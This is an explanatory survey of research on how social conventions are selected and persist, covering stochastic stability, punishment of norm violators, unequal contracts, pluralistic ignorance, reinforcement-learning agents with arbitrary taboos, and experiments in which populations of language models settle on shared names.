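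If error rates near all-G and all-B differ only by a constant factor, the stochastically stable state does not change. If agents near all-G err a tenth as often as agents near all-B, the group still spends almost all its time in all-B as errors become very rare. But errors in a real group are not vanishingly rare, so this limit may not describe its behaviour well. With error rates of 5 per cent near all-B and 0.5 per cent near all-G, the four errors that end all-G are 25 times less likely than the six that end all-B, so the group spends most of its time in all-G. With this tenfold difference, B has the advantage only when the error rate near all-B is below about 1 per cent.

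van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, answer Bergin and Lipman by letting the agents influence their own error rates. In their approach, an agent can reduce its errors by taking more care, but care is costly, so it takes most care where a mistake would cost most. A lone mistake costs 3 points in all-B and 2 in all-G. Errors are therefore rarer in all-B, which strengthens the original result. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that the cost of care is not what drives this conclusion. What matters is that agents look at how much they would lose by a mistake.

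The disagreement is therefore about what makes agents deviate. Agents who experiment when their payoffs are low will deviate more in all-B, where they get 3 instead of 5. Agents who are careful when a mistake would lose them a lot of payoff will deviate more in all-G, where a mistake loses them less. Both descriptions seem reasonable, and we can't tell from the payoff table which is right.

Later work shows how far the original result extends. Newton (2018), in *Building Stable Conventions*, builds on a theorem that Marcin Peski published in 2010. The theorem uses a test of whether an agent's choice rule leans towards one of two options, B or G. The test compares the probability that an agent playing B switches to G with the probability that it switches from G to B after the labels are swapped, so that everyone who played B now plays G and everyone who played G now plays B. The rule leans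 towards B if the second probability is always at least as high as the first, and remains so when even more of the others play B. If every agent's rule leans towards B, the state in which everyone plays B is stochastically stable.

For example, suppose two of the nine others play G. An agent that plays B gets 3 and would get 10/9, or about 1.1, from G, so switching to G by mistake lowers its payoff by about 1.9. After the labels are swapped, two of the nine others play B. The agent now gets 35/9, or about 3.9, from G and would get 3 from B, so switching to B by mistake lowers its payoff by only about 0.9. The mistaken switch to B loses less, so any best-response rule passes the test if mistakes with smaller losses are at least as common as mistakes with larger ones. This includes rules with a constant error rate and the widely used logit rule, in which an option becomes steadily more likely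 as its payoff rises. Bergin and Lipman's contented agents fail the test because they leave B more readily than they leave G.

Newton shows that rules which pass the test can be used in any combination. One agent may switch between several, different agents may use different ones, and agents may act together or separately. Peski's theorem also holds for every interaction network, whether errors are constant or depend on payoffs. So selecting the risk-dominant convention requires certain kinds of errors, but not identical agents or a particular network.

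Experiments suggest that people don't follow a single simple rule. Newton cites studies in which people partly chose best responses and partly imitated others, and studies of coordination games in which some deviations appeared intentional. People who deviate on purpose would presumably try G in an all-B group more often than B in an all-G group, which would favour G.

The list of options can matter as much as the error rate. Weidenholzer describes a result by Chongmin Kim and Kam-Chau Wong in which adding a useless third option changes the selected convention. Suppose agents can also choose X, which gives them −40 in every meeting. A B-player who meets an X-player gets −30, and a G-player who meets one gets 0. No agent would choose X deliberately, since G and B both give more whatever the partner does. But if one agent in an all-B group of ten plays X by mistake, each B-player's average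 falls to (8 × 3 − 30)/9, or about −0.7, while G would give 0. The B-players then do best to switch to G if they act before the mistake is corrected. A single error is now enough to leave all-B, while leaving all-G still takes four, so the model selects G.

Agents with many possible behaviours have many possible mistakes of this sort, so a two-option table may leave out the mistake that decides the outcome. When agents interact only with their neighbours on a large circle, B needs only a few errors to become established, and the number needed to remove it grows with the circle. On a large enough circle, therefore, neither Bergin and Lipman's objection nor the addition of useless options changes the selection of B. With three or more serious options, however, a circle and a fully mixed group may select different conventions.

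Ille questions whether errors become rare, since agents who have almost nothing to lose by deviating will probably keep doing so. If errors remain frequent and neither convention has a clear advantage in its tipping share, the group may stay near a mixture of the two and never settle on one.

### When does the efficient convention win?

B's main advantage is that its payoff is 3 whatever the partner does. Social learning can select the efficient convention if B loses this safe payoff, if agents ignore the risk of a mismatch, or if they can avoid mismatches.

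In *Social Coordination and Social Change*, Young (1996) studies games in which all players get zero if their choices don't match. Young proves that in these games the usual process of best responses and rare errors always selects an efficient convention, and that where interests differ, this convention leaves no group too dissatisfied. In the example of agents that rate one another's answers, B is safe only because G-players, who admit doubt, still give B-players' confident answers a middling score of 3. If they gave 0 instead, the tipping share for G would be 3 / (5 + 3) = 3/8, and a large group would select G.

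#### Copying successful agents

*Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996) keeps the original payoffs but changes how agents learn. The agents play in random pairs, then adopt whichever option actually earned more on average. Weidenholzer explains the result with a slightly simpler rule, in which everyone copies the agent with the highest payoff.

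Suppose two agents in an all-B group of ten play G by mistake and are then paired with each other, a one-in-nine chance. They get 5 each while everyone else gets 3, so the others copy them. Two errors are enough to end all-B. Ending all-G takes at least five, because there must be no pair of G-players left to copy. Ignoring the luck of the pairing and other counting factors, a 5 per cent error rate favours G by 8,000 to 1. The margin is smaller if agents compare average earnings, as in Robson and Vega-Redondo's model. Three errors can then end all-G if each B-player meets a G-player, but two are still enough to end all-B.

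G spreads in Robson and Vega-Redondo's model because two G-players who happen to be matched can get the full reward before either has met a B-player. Imitation alone isn't enough. Agents in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's original model also adopted the more successful option, but success was measured over every possible pairing. Two G-players in a group of ten would meet each other in only one of their nine pairings, for an average reward of 5/9, and nobody would copy them. Robson and Vega-Redondo also found that the group reaches the efficient convention fairly quickly. But Miękisz's *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* shows that the long-run result with random opponents depends on the group's size and the error rate, so the limit for very rare errors doesn't describe every case.

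The convention selected also depends on what agents can observe. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer model agents who stand in a circle and copy the most successful agent among themselves and their neighbours. With one neighbour on each side, they still select the risk-dominant convention. A G-player at the edge of a block gets a total of 5 from its two neighbours, while the B-player next to it gets 6, so G doesn't spread.

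G can spread when each player has two neighbours on each side. In a row of four G-players surrounded by B-players, each of the inner two has three G neighbours and gets 15 points, while every B-player gets 12. The nearest B-players can see that an inner G-player earns more, so they switch, and the block grows. In a large enough circle, the efficient convention becomes the stochastically stable one. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer obtained the same result for smaller neighbourhoods when agents could also see the payoffs of players they didn't interact with.

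#### Choosing whom to meet

*Competition Among Conventions* (Oechssler, 1993) describes a model in which agents reach the efficient convention without any errors. The agents live in towns, and at the start each possible convention is in use in one of them. An agent with a chance to change picks both a town and an option. In the G and B game, agents in B-town get 3 and see that playing G in G-town pays 5. They move when they get the chance, until B-town is empty. G replaces B here because nobody has to persuade a whole group to change.

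The result still holds with some contact between towns. Suppose an agent meets someone from its own town with probability δ, and otherwise meets someone drawn from the whole population. If half the population starts in each town, the expected payoff from playing G in G-town is 5δ + 2.5(1 − δ), which is more than 3 when δ is above 20 per cent. If only a tenth of the population starts in G-town, δ must be above about 56 per cent. A small community with a better norm must therefore be more isolated than a large one to keep it.

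Oechssler's agents choose between conventions that already exist, so his model doesn't explain how a better one begins. Weidenholzer describes a similar model by Jeffrey Ely, which has two islands and lets agents make errors. If everyone is playing B on one island, a single agent may move to the empty island by mistake and play G there. The others then do best by joining that agent. One error is therefore enough to leave all-B, while the number of errors needed to leave all-G grows with the population.

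Agents may also choose their partners one by one. In a model by Sanjeev Goyal and Fernando Vega-Redondo, agents pay a cost *c* for each link to a partner and care about their total payoff. A G-player links only to other G-players, because a link to a B-player earns nothing. A B-player links to everyone as long as *c* is below 3. In a large group, G earns more in total when the share of G-players is above (3 − *c*)/(5 − *c*). This threshold is the usual 3/5 when *c* is 0, one half when *c* is 1, and one third when *c* is 2, so the model selects G only if *c* is above 1. When *c* is low, B-players' larger number of partners makes up for their lower payoff from each.

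Agents in these models can easily leave bad partners. Ahmed Anwar limited that freedom in the island model by capping the number of agents on each island. With 100 agents and the payoffs in the G and B table, agents on both islands play B if each island has room for fewer than 60. If each has room for 70, one island fills with 70 agents playing G. The other 30 would like to join them but can't, and they do best to keep playing B with one another.

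## Why do harmful conventions persist?

In the G and B game, all-B lasts because an agent that switches to G alone loses 3 points. It lasts without anyone enforcing it or gaining from it. Many harmful conventions also persist for other reasons. Members may punish anyone who breaks the rule, one group may gain at another's expense, or people may enforce a rule they privately dislike because everyone else seems to support it.

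### Punishing people who don't punish

Punishing someone usually burdens the punisher, if only with lost time or an awkward conversation. A group member who cooperates but leaves the punishment to others does slightly better than one who punishes. If people copy whoever does best, punishment should die out, along with the cooperation it sustains.

In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) model moralists, who follow the group's rule and punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish. If punishment is severe enough, a group of moralists is stable, meaning that no rare alternative strategy does better. The rule need not benefit the group, hence "or anything else" in the title. Their examples of what a group might enforce include wearing a tie, being kind to animals and eating the brains of dead relatives.

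A simplified example shows how punishment can keep a harmful custom in place. Suppose a group of ten has a custom that takes 5 points from each member every round and benefits nobody. Each punishment takes 2 points from its target and 1 from the punisher. A member who drops the custom saves 5 points but loses 18, because the other nine punish that member. A member who keeps the custom but refuses to punish the offender saves 1 point but loses 16, because the remaining eight punish the refusal.

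More generally, let *n* be the size of the group, *c* the cost of following the custom, *k* the loss from each punishment and *d* the cost of delivering one. The custom is stable against a lone offender, and against a lone member who won't punish that offender, if

(*n* − 1) × *k* > *c* and (*n* − 2) × *k* > *d*

Neither condition depends on whether the custom benefits the group. In this example, a custom that wasted 17 points per member would survive as easily as one that benefited everybody. Enforcing it would also take little punishment, since members only have to punish one another after a mistake.

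The same arithmetic shows why such a custom is hard to start. A lone moralist loses 9 points by punishing the other nine members, and none of them changes, because each loses only 2 points when punished but would lose 5 by following the custom. It takes three punishers to make the custom worth following. Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles addressed this problem in a 2010 model, described in Scientific American, in which members punish cheaters collectively.

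Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, doubt that people punish those who fail to punish, then punish those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on forever. They think this infinite chain is logically sound but looks like a mathematical trick. In their own model, the chain stops after a fixed number of steps, and a mild tendency to copy the majority keeps punishment stable.

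Their agents learn partly by copying whoever earns most and partly by copying whatever is most common. Let α be the weight on copying the majority, from 0 to 1. Without punishment, α must be above 0.5 to keep people cooperating at a cost to themselves. Henrich and Boyd think that is unrealistic, because no new practice could then spread, however useful it was. Much less conformity is enough to keep people punishing. When almost everyone cooperates, punishers only have to act after mistakes, so they earn almost as much as members who never punish. The weight needed is roughly

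α > error rate × (cost of punishing ÷ loss from a punishment)

With the costs above and a 1 per cent error rate, this is 0.01 × ½, or half a per cent. If people conform even less than that, a further level of punishment can still sustain cooperation. Members need to punish a non-punisher only when one person has failed to cooperate and another has then failed to punish them, which is rarer still. At some level the cost of punishing becomes so small that even very weak conformity outweighs it. Stable punishment at that level makes it worthwhile to punish at the level below, and so on down to cooperation.

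Henrich and Boyd present their model as an explanation of cooperation, but it explains behavior that benefits no one just as well. In the model, the whole group, including defectors, shares the benefit of cooperation equally, so the benefit cancels out when an agent compares cooperating with defecting, and the result would be the same if the benefit were zero.

People do use punishment to enforce harmful norms. In a standard public goods game, players pay into a fund that benefits the whole group, although each would earn more by keeping the money. *Peer Punishment Promotes Enforcement of Bad Social Norms* (Abbink et al., 2017) changed the game so that paying in made both the contributor and the group worse off. When players could punish one another, they contributed more, which reduced the group's earnings. In a second experiment, most participants judged not contributing to be socially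 inappropriate, whether or not punishment was possible. They had probably brought a sensible norm about helping the group into a game where it did harm.

### Selection between groups

If punishment can hold almost any norm in place, it is not obvious why so many norms are useful. Boyd, in his work with Richerson and with Henrich, attributes this to selection between groups. Different groups happen to reach different equilibria, and punishment and conformity keep them there. Groups with a cooperative norm then prosper, and their norm spreads, for example because members of poorer groups copy their richer neighbours.

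Competition and copying between groups can correct a bad norm only if differences between the groups last. Henrich and Boyd reject the genetic version of the argument for humans because too many people move and marry between populations for genetic differences to last. Cultural differences can survive more movement if newcomers adopt the local majority's behaviour. But a single population of agents in a training run has no other groups to compete with or copy, so this process can't correct its bad norms.

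Selection between groups also does not depend on harm to people outside them. For example, petrol stations that keep their prices high together earn more than stations that compete, so stations in other towns have an incentive to copy them, even though customers pay more.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, Rebers and Koopmans (2012) had people play a prisoner's dilemma in groups. Competition with another group made them more willing to punish defectors in their own group, as the theory predicts, but had no effect on the perverse punishment of cooperators.

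Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argue that modest punishment can support a good deal of cooperation without competition between groups. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, studied how groups pass on the practice of punishment, using series of ten-student groups in which each group represented a generation. Each group played ten rounds of a public goods game in which punishment worked better when more students joined in. In one experiment, each group received written advice from the previous group, and in another, some students stayed on for the next game. Over the generations, the groups came to coordinate their punishment of defectors.

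### Unequal contracts between groups

In the models above, everyone bears the same costs. Many harmful conventions instead divide the gains between a favoured group and a disadvantaged one, like the terms of sharecropping in Indian villages. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017), in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, study such cases with what they call a contract game. A poor agent and a rich agent must agree on an equal or an unequal contract, and both get nothing if they don't. The game works like this with sample payoffs:

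| | Rich agent plays equal | Rich agent plays unequal |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor agent plays equal** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Poor agent plays unequal** | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

The first number in each cell is the poor agent's payoff. Both contracts are equilibria. The equal contract has a higher total payoff (6 versus 5), but rich agents prefer the unequal one.

Hwang and colleagues give segregated seating on buses in the American South as an example. Under the unequal convention, black passengers sat at the back and white passengers at the front. The equal alternative was first come, first served. A passenger of either race who followed the equal rule while everyone else followed the unequal one would hold up the bus.

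#### Young's contract theorem

The theory of rare random errors is encouraging here. Young's 1998 contract theorem makes precise his claim that the selected convention leaves no group too dissatisfied. Under the theorem, a population will spend most of its time at an efficient contract where the worse-off group's payoff is as high as possible, with each group's payoff measured as a share of the most it could get under any feasible contract.

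In the example, the poor can get at most 3 and the rich at most 4. The equal contract gives the poor all of their maximum and the rich ¾ of theirs, so the lower share is ¾. The unequal contract gives the poor only ⅓ of their maximum, so the theorem selects the equal contract.

Counting errors gives the same result. Suppose the unequal contract is in force and a share *p* of the poor start to insist on equal terms. A rich agent gets 4 × (1 − *p*) on average by holding out and 3 × *p* by giving way, so the rich give way when *p* reaches 4/7. The other thresholds follow in the same way:

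| | If the rich deviate | If the poor deviate |
|---|---|---|
| To end the unequal contract | 1/4 of the rich | 4/7 of the poor |
| To end the equal contract | 3/4 of the rich | 3/7 of the poor |

If errors are random, the population leaves each contract by the route that needs the fewest errors. With 28 agents in each group, 7 errors by the rich end the unequal contract, while 12 errors by the poor are needed to end the equal one. The equal contract is harder to leave, so it is stochastically stable.

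Hwang and colleagues object to how conventions change in this model. The unequal contract ends when enough rich agents accidentally offer fair terms, and the equal one ends when enough poor agents accidentally accept worse terms. In both cases, the agents who cause the change lose from it. They argue that people in history who broke an unequal convention usually did so on purpose and stood to gain from its end.

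#### Deviating on purpose

Hwang and colleagues therefore let agents deviate mainly towards the contract their own group prefers. At the extreme, the poor never accept the unequal contract by accident, and the rich never offer the equal one by accident. Only two of the four thresholds then matter. The unequal contract ends if 4/7 of the poor deviate from it, and the equal contract ends if 3/4 of the rich deviate from it.

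With 28 agents in each group, it takes 16 poor agents to end the unequal contract and 21 rich agents to restore it, so the equal contract is easier to reach than to leave. If the number of poor agents doubles to 56, it takes 32 of them to end the unequal contract but still only 21 rich agents to restore it, so the unequal contract becomes stochastically stable. The change happens when the ratio of poor to rich agents passes (3/4) ÷ (4/7) = 21/16, or about 1.31 to 1.

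A larger group is at a disadvantage because a large share of its members rarely deviate at the same time by chance. Large groups take so long to leave a convention for the same reason. A lower rate of deviation has the same effect as a larger group, so the poor are also at a disadvantage if protest is more dangerous for them and a smaller share of them risk it.

This argument depends on agents deviating independently. Hwang and colleagues note that real acts of defiance are likely to be at least somewhat correlated. If an organisation can get half the poor to act on the same day, being numerous no longer holds them back in this way and may well help them.

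#### How deliberate must deviations be?

Most deviations are probably partly random and partly deliberate. In the full model, agents deviate towards their own group's preferred contract at a small rate ε and towards the other contract at rate ε^ι. When ι (iota) is 1, the two rates are equal and deviations are random. A higher ι lowers the second rate, making deviations more deliberate. The unequal contract prevails only if the poor are numerous enough and ι is high enough.

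In this example, ι must be above 3, which is the equal payoff (3) divided by what the poor get under the unequal contract (1). This condition is demanding, because if the poor insist on fair terms 5 per cent of the time, the rich must offer such terms less than about once in 8,000 chances.

Hwang and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and Neary that gives some idea of a realistic value for ι. Participants deviated 20.85 per cent of the time when the best response was the option they liked less, and 2.25 per cent of the time when it was the one they preferred. These rates correspond to an ι of about 2.4. By this rough measure, people deviate deliberately, but not enough so to sustain the 1-and-4 contract.

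They could sustain a milder inequality. If the unequal contract gave the poor 2 and the rich 4, ι would only need to exceed 1.5, and the poor would only need to outnumber the rich by 1.05 to 1. Random errors would still select the equal contract. So Young's theorem seems most likely to fail where the unequal contract is only moderately bad for the disadvantaged group.

Hwang and colleagues extend the result to networks, where the unequal contract can persist if the poor deal mostly with people nearby while the elite have wider contacts. Their model leaves out unequal penalties, since both sides get zero when they disagree. In the segregated South, a black passenger who refused to give up a bus seat risked much more than the white passenger who wanted it. A larger penalty for the poor would presumably make them less willing to deviate and help the unequal contract last.

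### Enforcing a norm that nobody likes

A convention can also appear to have more support than it does. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) discusses research by Hubert O'Gorman, who found that white Americans in the late 1960s greatly overestimated how many other whites favoured segregation. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance: most people in a group privately reject a norm but think that most of the others accept it. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found it among American students, who were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they thought other students were. James Kitts found it in five vegetarian housing cooperatives, whose members overestimated support for dietary rules that people enforced in public and broke in private.

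People comply with such a norm because they fear what others will do if they don't. In an experiment by Solomon Asch, participants agreed with a group's judgement that they knew to be false, and stopped doing so when they could answer anonymously. It is harder to explain why anyone would pressure others to follow a rule that they themselves would like to be rid of.

Centola and colleagues suggest that people enforce conventions they don't believe in to look sincere. Someone who admires an obscure scholar only to fit in may worry that true admirers will notice. Sneering at people who don't understand the scholar is an easy way to seem genuine. In a witch hunt, accusing a neighbour serves the same purpose. Each person who does this adds to the pressure on everyone else.

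Willer and Macy later tested this idea with Ko Kuwabara in two experiments, a staged wine tasting and an evaluation of an academic text. In both experiments, participants who had conformed under social pressure then publicly criticised the one person who had not. A third study found that enforcing a norm made observers think the enforcer truly supported it.

#### How a few believers can convert a population

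Game theorists already knew that universal enforcement of an unpopular norm can be an equilibrium. If everyone else punishes both deviance and tolerance of deviance, each person does best to join in. Macy adds that the threat of punishment is credible because it is in people's interest to carry it out. But this doesn't explain how a population that dislikes the norm would come to enforce it, so Centola and colleagues simulated the process.

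Their agents are either true believers, who always follow the norm, or disbelievers, who privately oppose it. Each agent can also put pressure on its neighbours to comply or to deviate. A disbeliever complies when

(neighbours enforcing the norm − neighbours enforcing deviance) ÷ all neighbours > *S*

where *S*, between 0 and 1, is the strength of its convictions. Under enough pressure it will enforce the norm too.

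Suppose agents live on a large grid and each has eight neighbours, including diagonals. *S* is 0.2, so a disbeliever complies when two of its eight neighbours (0.25) enforce the norm. Suppose also that a disbeliever starts enforcing the norm when three neighbours do, and that nobody enforces deviance. Three true believers in a row are then enough to get everyone on the grid to enforce the norm. The agents directly above and below the middle believer each have three enforcing neighbours, so they start enforcing too. The four agents diagonal to the middle believer then have three enforcing neighbours each, and when they join in, they complete a solid block of nine. An agent beside the middle of any edge of the block also has three enforcing neighbours, so the block keeps growing.

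If the same three believers are in a population of 1,000 where everyone observes everyone else, they make up about 0.3 per cent of what each agent sees, and nobody complies. Centola and colleagues likewise found that a highly unpopular norm cannot take over a fully connected population but can start locally and spread when agents see only their neighbours.

They also found that adding connections between distant agents makes takeover less likely. In the example, if a distant stranger who ignores the norm replaces one of the three enforcers beside an agent, only two enforcers remain. The agent will comply but won't pressure others, and the spread can stop there.

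More surprisingly, a larger number of true believers also made takeover less likely. Believers in the model enforce the norm only when they are dissatisfied with how others behave. This is probably because believers who live among other believers have less to be dissatisfied with, so they put less pressure on anyone else.

#### How fragile are unpopular norms?

Whether one dissenter can end a harmful norm depends on whether people would really enforce it. If they only think that others would, one open dissenter may be enough, like the child in Hans Christian Andersen's story who says the emperor is naked. Timur Kuran has described how public support for a regime can collapse once a few people say what they think and others follow. But if people enforce the norm to protect themselves, the first dissenter will be penalized, even by people who agree.

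Most of Abbink and colleagues' players, by contrast, thought that people ought to contribute, so telling them what the others privately believed would only have confirmed the norm.

### Can pointless rules help?

In research so far, punishment has kept useless or harmful rules in place. A small body of work from 2018 to 2022 argues that some useless rules help groups enforce useful ones.

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule silly if breaking it has no direct effect on anyone else's welfare. Their example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and mending arrows, use only dark feathers, and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used 9, since they shot most of their game with a shotgun. Other villagers mock the one man who makes longer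 arrows with bright feathers. These rules matter a great deal to the Awá, and "silly" means only that the rules have no direct material effects.

#### Silly rules as information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents in which some members punish rule-breakers and others never do. When an important rule applies, an agent at risk of harm gains 1 point if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not. When a silly rule applies, the agent gains and loses nothing but still learns whether the bystander would have punished. An agent can leave the group at any time for a payoff of zero, so if signalling barely reduces payoffs, staying is worthwhile when more than half the members are punishers.

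In the main test, 60 per cent of agents were punishers, but the researchers made the agents unsure of this. Each agent started with the correct estimate, held with about as much confidence as two observations would give. If it met one non-punisher, its estimate fell from 60 to 40 per cent, and it might leave a group that was worth staying in. Silly rules gave agents more chances to correct such mistakes. When silly rules made up 90 per cent of interactions, about 75 per cent of groups survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members left on average. Groups with fewer silly rules collapsed more often, and those that survived lost most of their members.

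Silly rules also helped when too few members were punishers. At 40 per cent, membership did agents more harm than good, so it was better that groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

These benefits depend on enforcement being only a small burden. Punishers give up a little of their payoff each time they signal that they will act, and when 90 per cent of the rules are silly, they have to signal ten times as often for the same number of important interactions. When agents already knew how many punishers there were, they learned nothing new from silly rules, which only made the groups more likely to shrink or collapse.

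#### Silly rules as practice

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried a similar idea with reinforcement learning agents in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020). They published a revised version in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. The agents were neural networks that started with no knowledge of the game. Twelve learned together, eight at a time, in a small two-dimensional world of coloured berries.

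Each berry was worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 time steps, and from then on every berry was worth 1 point. The delay made it very hard to work out which colour was poisonous.

Agents could also fire a beam at one another, which cost the user 20 points and the target 35. Köster and colleagues compared three sets of rules:

- With no taboo, agents had to discover the poison for themselves.
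- With one taboo, an agent that ate a poisonous berry changed colour in the eyes of the others, and anyone who hit it with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20.
- With two taboos, the same thing also happened to an agent that ate one kind of harmless berry.

Agents with no taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Agents with one taboo first learned to aim the beam at offenders and, once enough of them could do it, learned to avoid the forbidden berries. Agents with two taboos broke the rules more often at first, since there were twice as many forbidden berries. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries than the agents with one taboo and spent less time poisoned.

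Köster and colleagues attribute this to a difference between enforcing a rule and obeying it. An agent that has learned to chase and hit offenders can use that skill to enforce any rule, but it has to learn separately which berries to avoid. The taboo on the harmless berry gave agents more practice at enforcement, and better enforcement made both taboos easier to learn.

Enforcing the extra taboo directly lowered the group's reward, because even a correct punishment takes 35 points from the target and gives the punisher only 15, a net loss of 20. Each berry eaten while poisoned loses an agent 3 points, so a punishment has to prevent about seven of them to make up for that loss. In the 2020 results, the extra taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle stages of learning. Köster and colleagues split training into ten periods and found a significant benefit in three of them, or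 two after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The benefit also tended to be larger with more players, more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison worked, though not consistently. One lasting advantage was that populations with two taboos did not relapse into punishing innocent agents. Some populations with a single taboo did, and the group lost 55 points each time.

The researchers chose the taboos and built in the reward for punishing offenders, so the experiment doesn't show that a group will find useful rules for itself. The additional taboo was also harmless to obey, because there were plenty of other berries. A taboo on the most nourishing food would have given agents just as much practice but left them hungrier.

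*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) reports that people change how they punish after watching others do it. It also investigates whether they apply what they learned to offences they haven't seen before.

To an agent that hasn't worked out the effects of the poison, the two taboos look the same, because breaking either one brings the same change of colour and the same loss of 35 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see a risk here for AI systems that learn human values by watching which rules people enforce. Such a system may do well while it can obey every rule, but when obeying them all becomes too hard, it may give up a rule against harming people as readily as a dress code.

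## Which conventions do groups of language models settle on?

The theoretical agents discussed so far learn by simple rules, such as playing the best response to a sample of past choices. Since about 2024, researchers have put groups of language models into similar games to see which conventions the models settle on.

In nearly all of these experiments, the agents adapt only through their prompts. Each prompt contains a record of the agent's recent games, and the agent's behavior changes with that record. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. The results therefore show how groups reach a convention while they interact, but are weaker evidence about what a model would learn from being trained on those interactions.

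### Agreeing on a name

In the naming game, players score by choosing the same name as their partner, and any name will do. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 copies of a language model play it. At each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see both players' choices and the points from its own last five meetings. The researchers didn't tell agents that they belonged to a group, and they shuffled the list before every choice so that its order couldn't guide them.

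With three of the four models tested, the whole group agreed on one letter by about round 15, where a round covers the whole population rather than a single meeting. Groups running on the oldest model, Llama-2-70b-Chat, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, and so did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

The payoffs are the same whichever letter a group settles on. With two letters, an agent that deviates alone loses 150 points whichever letter the others use, so the tipping share is 150 / (150 + 150), or one half. These groups still settled on some letters more often than others, whereas agents that treated the letters alike would settle on each equally often.

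Groups choosing from the whole alphabet always settled on A, because a single agent with no memory nearly always picks A. But groups also settled on some options more often than others when their members had no measurable preference.

#### How unbiased agents produce a biased group

To find the cause, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 trials with an empty memory, the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with choosing at random. Yet all 40 groups running on this model settled on M.

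After its first meeting, an agent almost always keeps a letter that matched and otherwise switches to its partner's letter. This treats Q and M nearly alike, so choices in the second meeting are still about even. The difference appears in the third meeting, most clearly when an agent has failed twice:

- If it played M against Q and then Q against M, it next picks M with probability 0.848.
- If it played Q against M and then M against Q, it next picks Q with probability 0.451.

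The two histories are mirror images, so an agent that treated the letters alike would copy its last partner equally often in both. This agent usually copies its last partner if that partner played M, but less than half the time if that partner played Q. If the two histories are equally common, agents that have failed twice pick M about 70 per cent of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, agents pick M 56 per cent of the time. An agent that plays M is then more likely to match its partner, and since agents keep letters that match, M's lead grows until everyone uses it.

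Peski's theorem also relies on swapping the labels and checking whether the agent's behaviour swaps too. In the third meeting, the probabilities lean towards M in all four pairs of mirror-image histories. In the second meeting they lean slightly towards Q, so anyone who stopped testing agents there would have predicted the wrong letter.

Ashery and colleagues also found a bias in a version of Llama-3.1 without the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so the bias doesn't come only from that training. It also depends on the labels. Groups running on Llama-3-70B-Instruct chose X over Y in all 40 runs and Alice over Bob in all 40, but F over J in only 24 of 40, which could easily happen by chance.

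#### Overturning a name

Ashery and colleagues then tested how firmly groups hold on to a convention. They started with every agent using the same letter and added a committed minority of agents that always used a different one, whatever the others did. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the whole group.

| Model | Runs ending in M and in Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
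|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 36 and 4 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 40 and 0 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 40 and 0 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 and 14 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

Groups running on Llama-3.1 abandoned Q without any outside pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed the same number in both directions, and its threshold is close to the 25 per cent found in a similar experiment with people. Its preference for M may be due to chance, since a fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time.

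Most of these thresholds are below the tipping share of one half. A committed minority can succeed with less than half the group because its members never switch back. Some agents happen to meet several committed members in a row and switch, which makes everyone else more likely to switch too. In a large group whose members copy the majority of their last five partners, a committed minority of about 17 per cent would be enough, assuming those partners are drawn independently.

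The exact numbers are a poor guide to other systems. The four models are old, dating from 2023 and 2024. The researchers ran each test ten times, or three times for Llama-3, and for three of the models they counted only conversions within 30 rounds. The Llama-3 tests also used a larger group and a shorter memory.

### Do newer experiments agree?

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) repeated the naming game with newer models that anyone can download, again using 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five. The study covered five types of game in 9,115 runs, and the only finding Bin Tareaf judged robust was that conventions formed.

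However, many of these groups hardly had to negotiate. Every agent saw the names in the same order and tended to pick the same ones, so their choices often matched from the start. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own order, seven of eight models still reached agreement but took one and a half to two and a half times as long, and the eighth no longer reached it reliably. Irrelevant details could also matter. One model stopped forming conventions when each agent's character was described in a table instead of a sentence.

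Critics have suggested that language models playing the naming game may be reproducing published experiments from their training data. That could explain why groups agree, but it would hardly explain why they choose M over Q. Ashery and colleagues also found biased agreement when the names were random strings.

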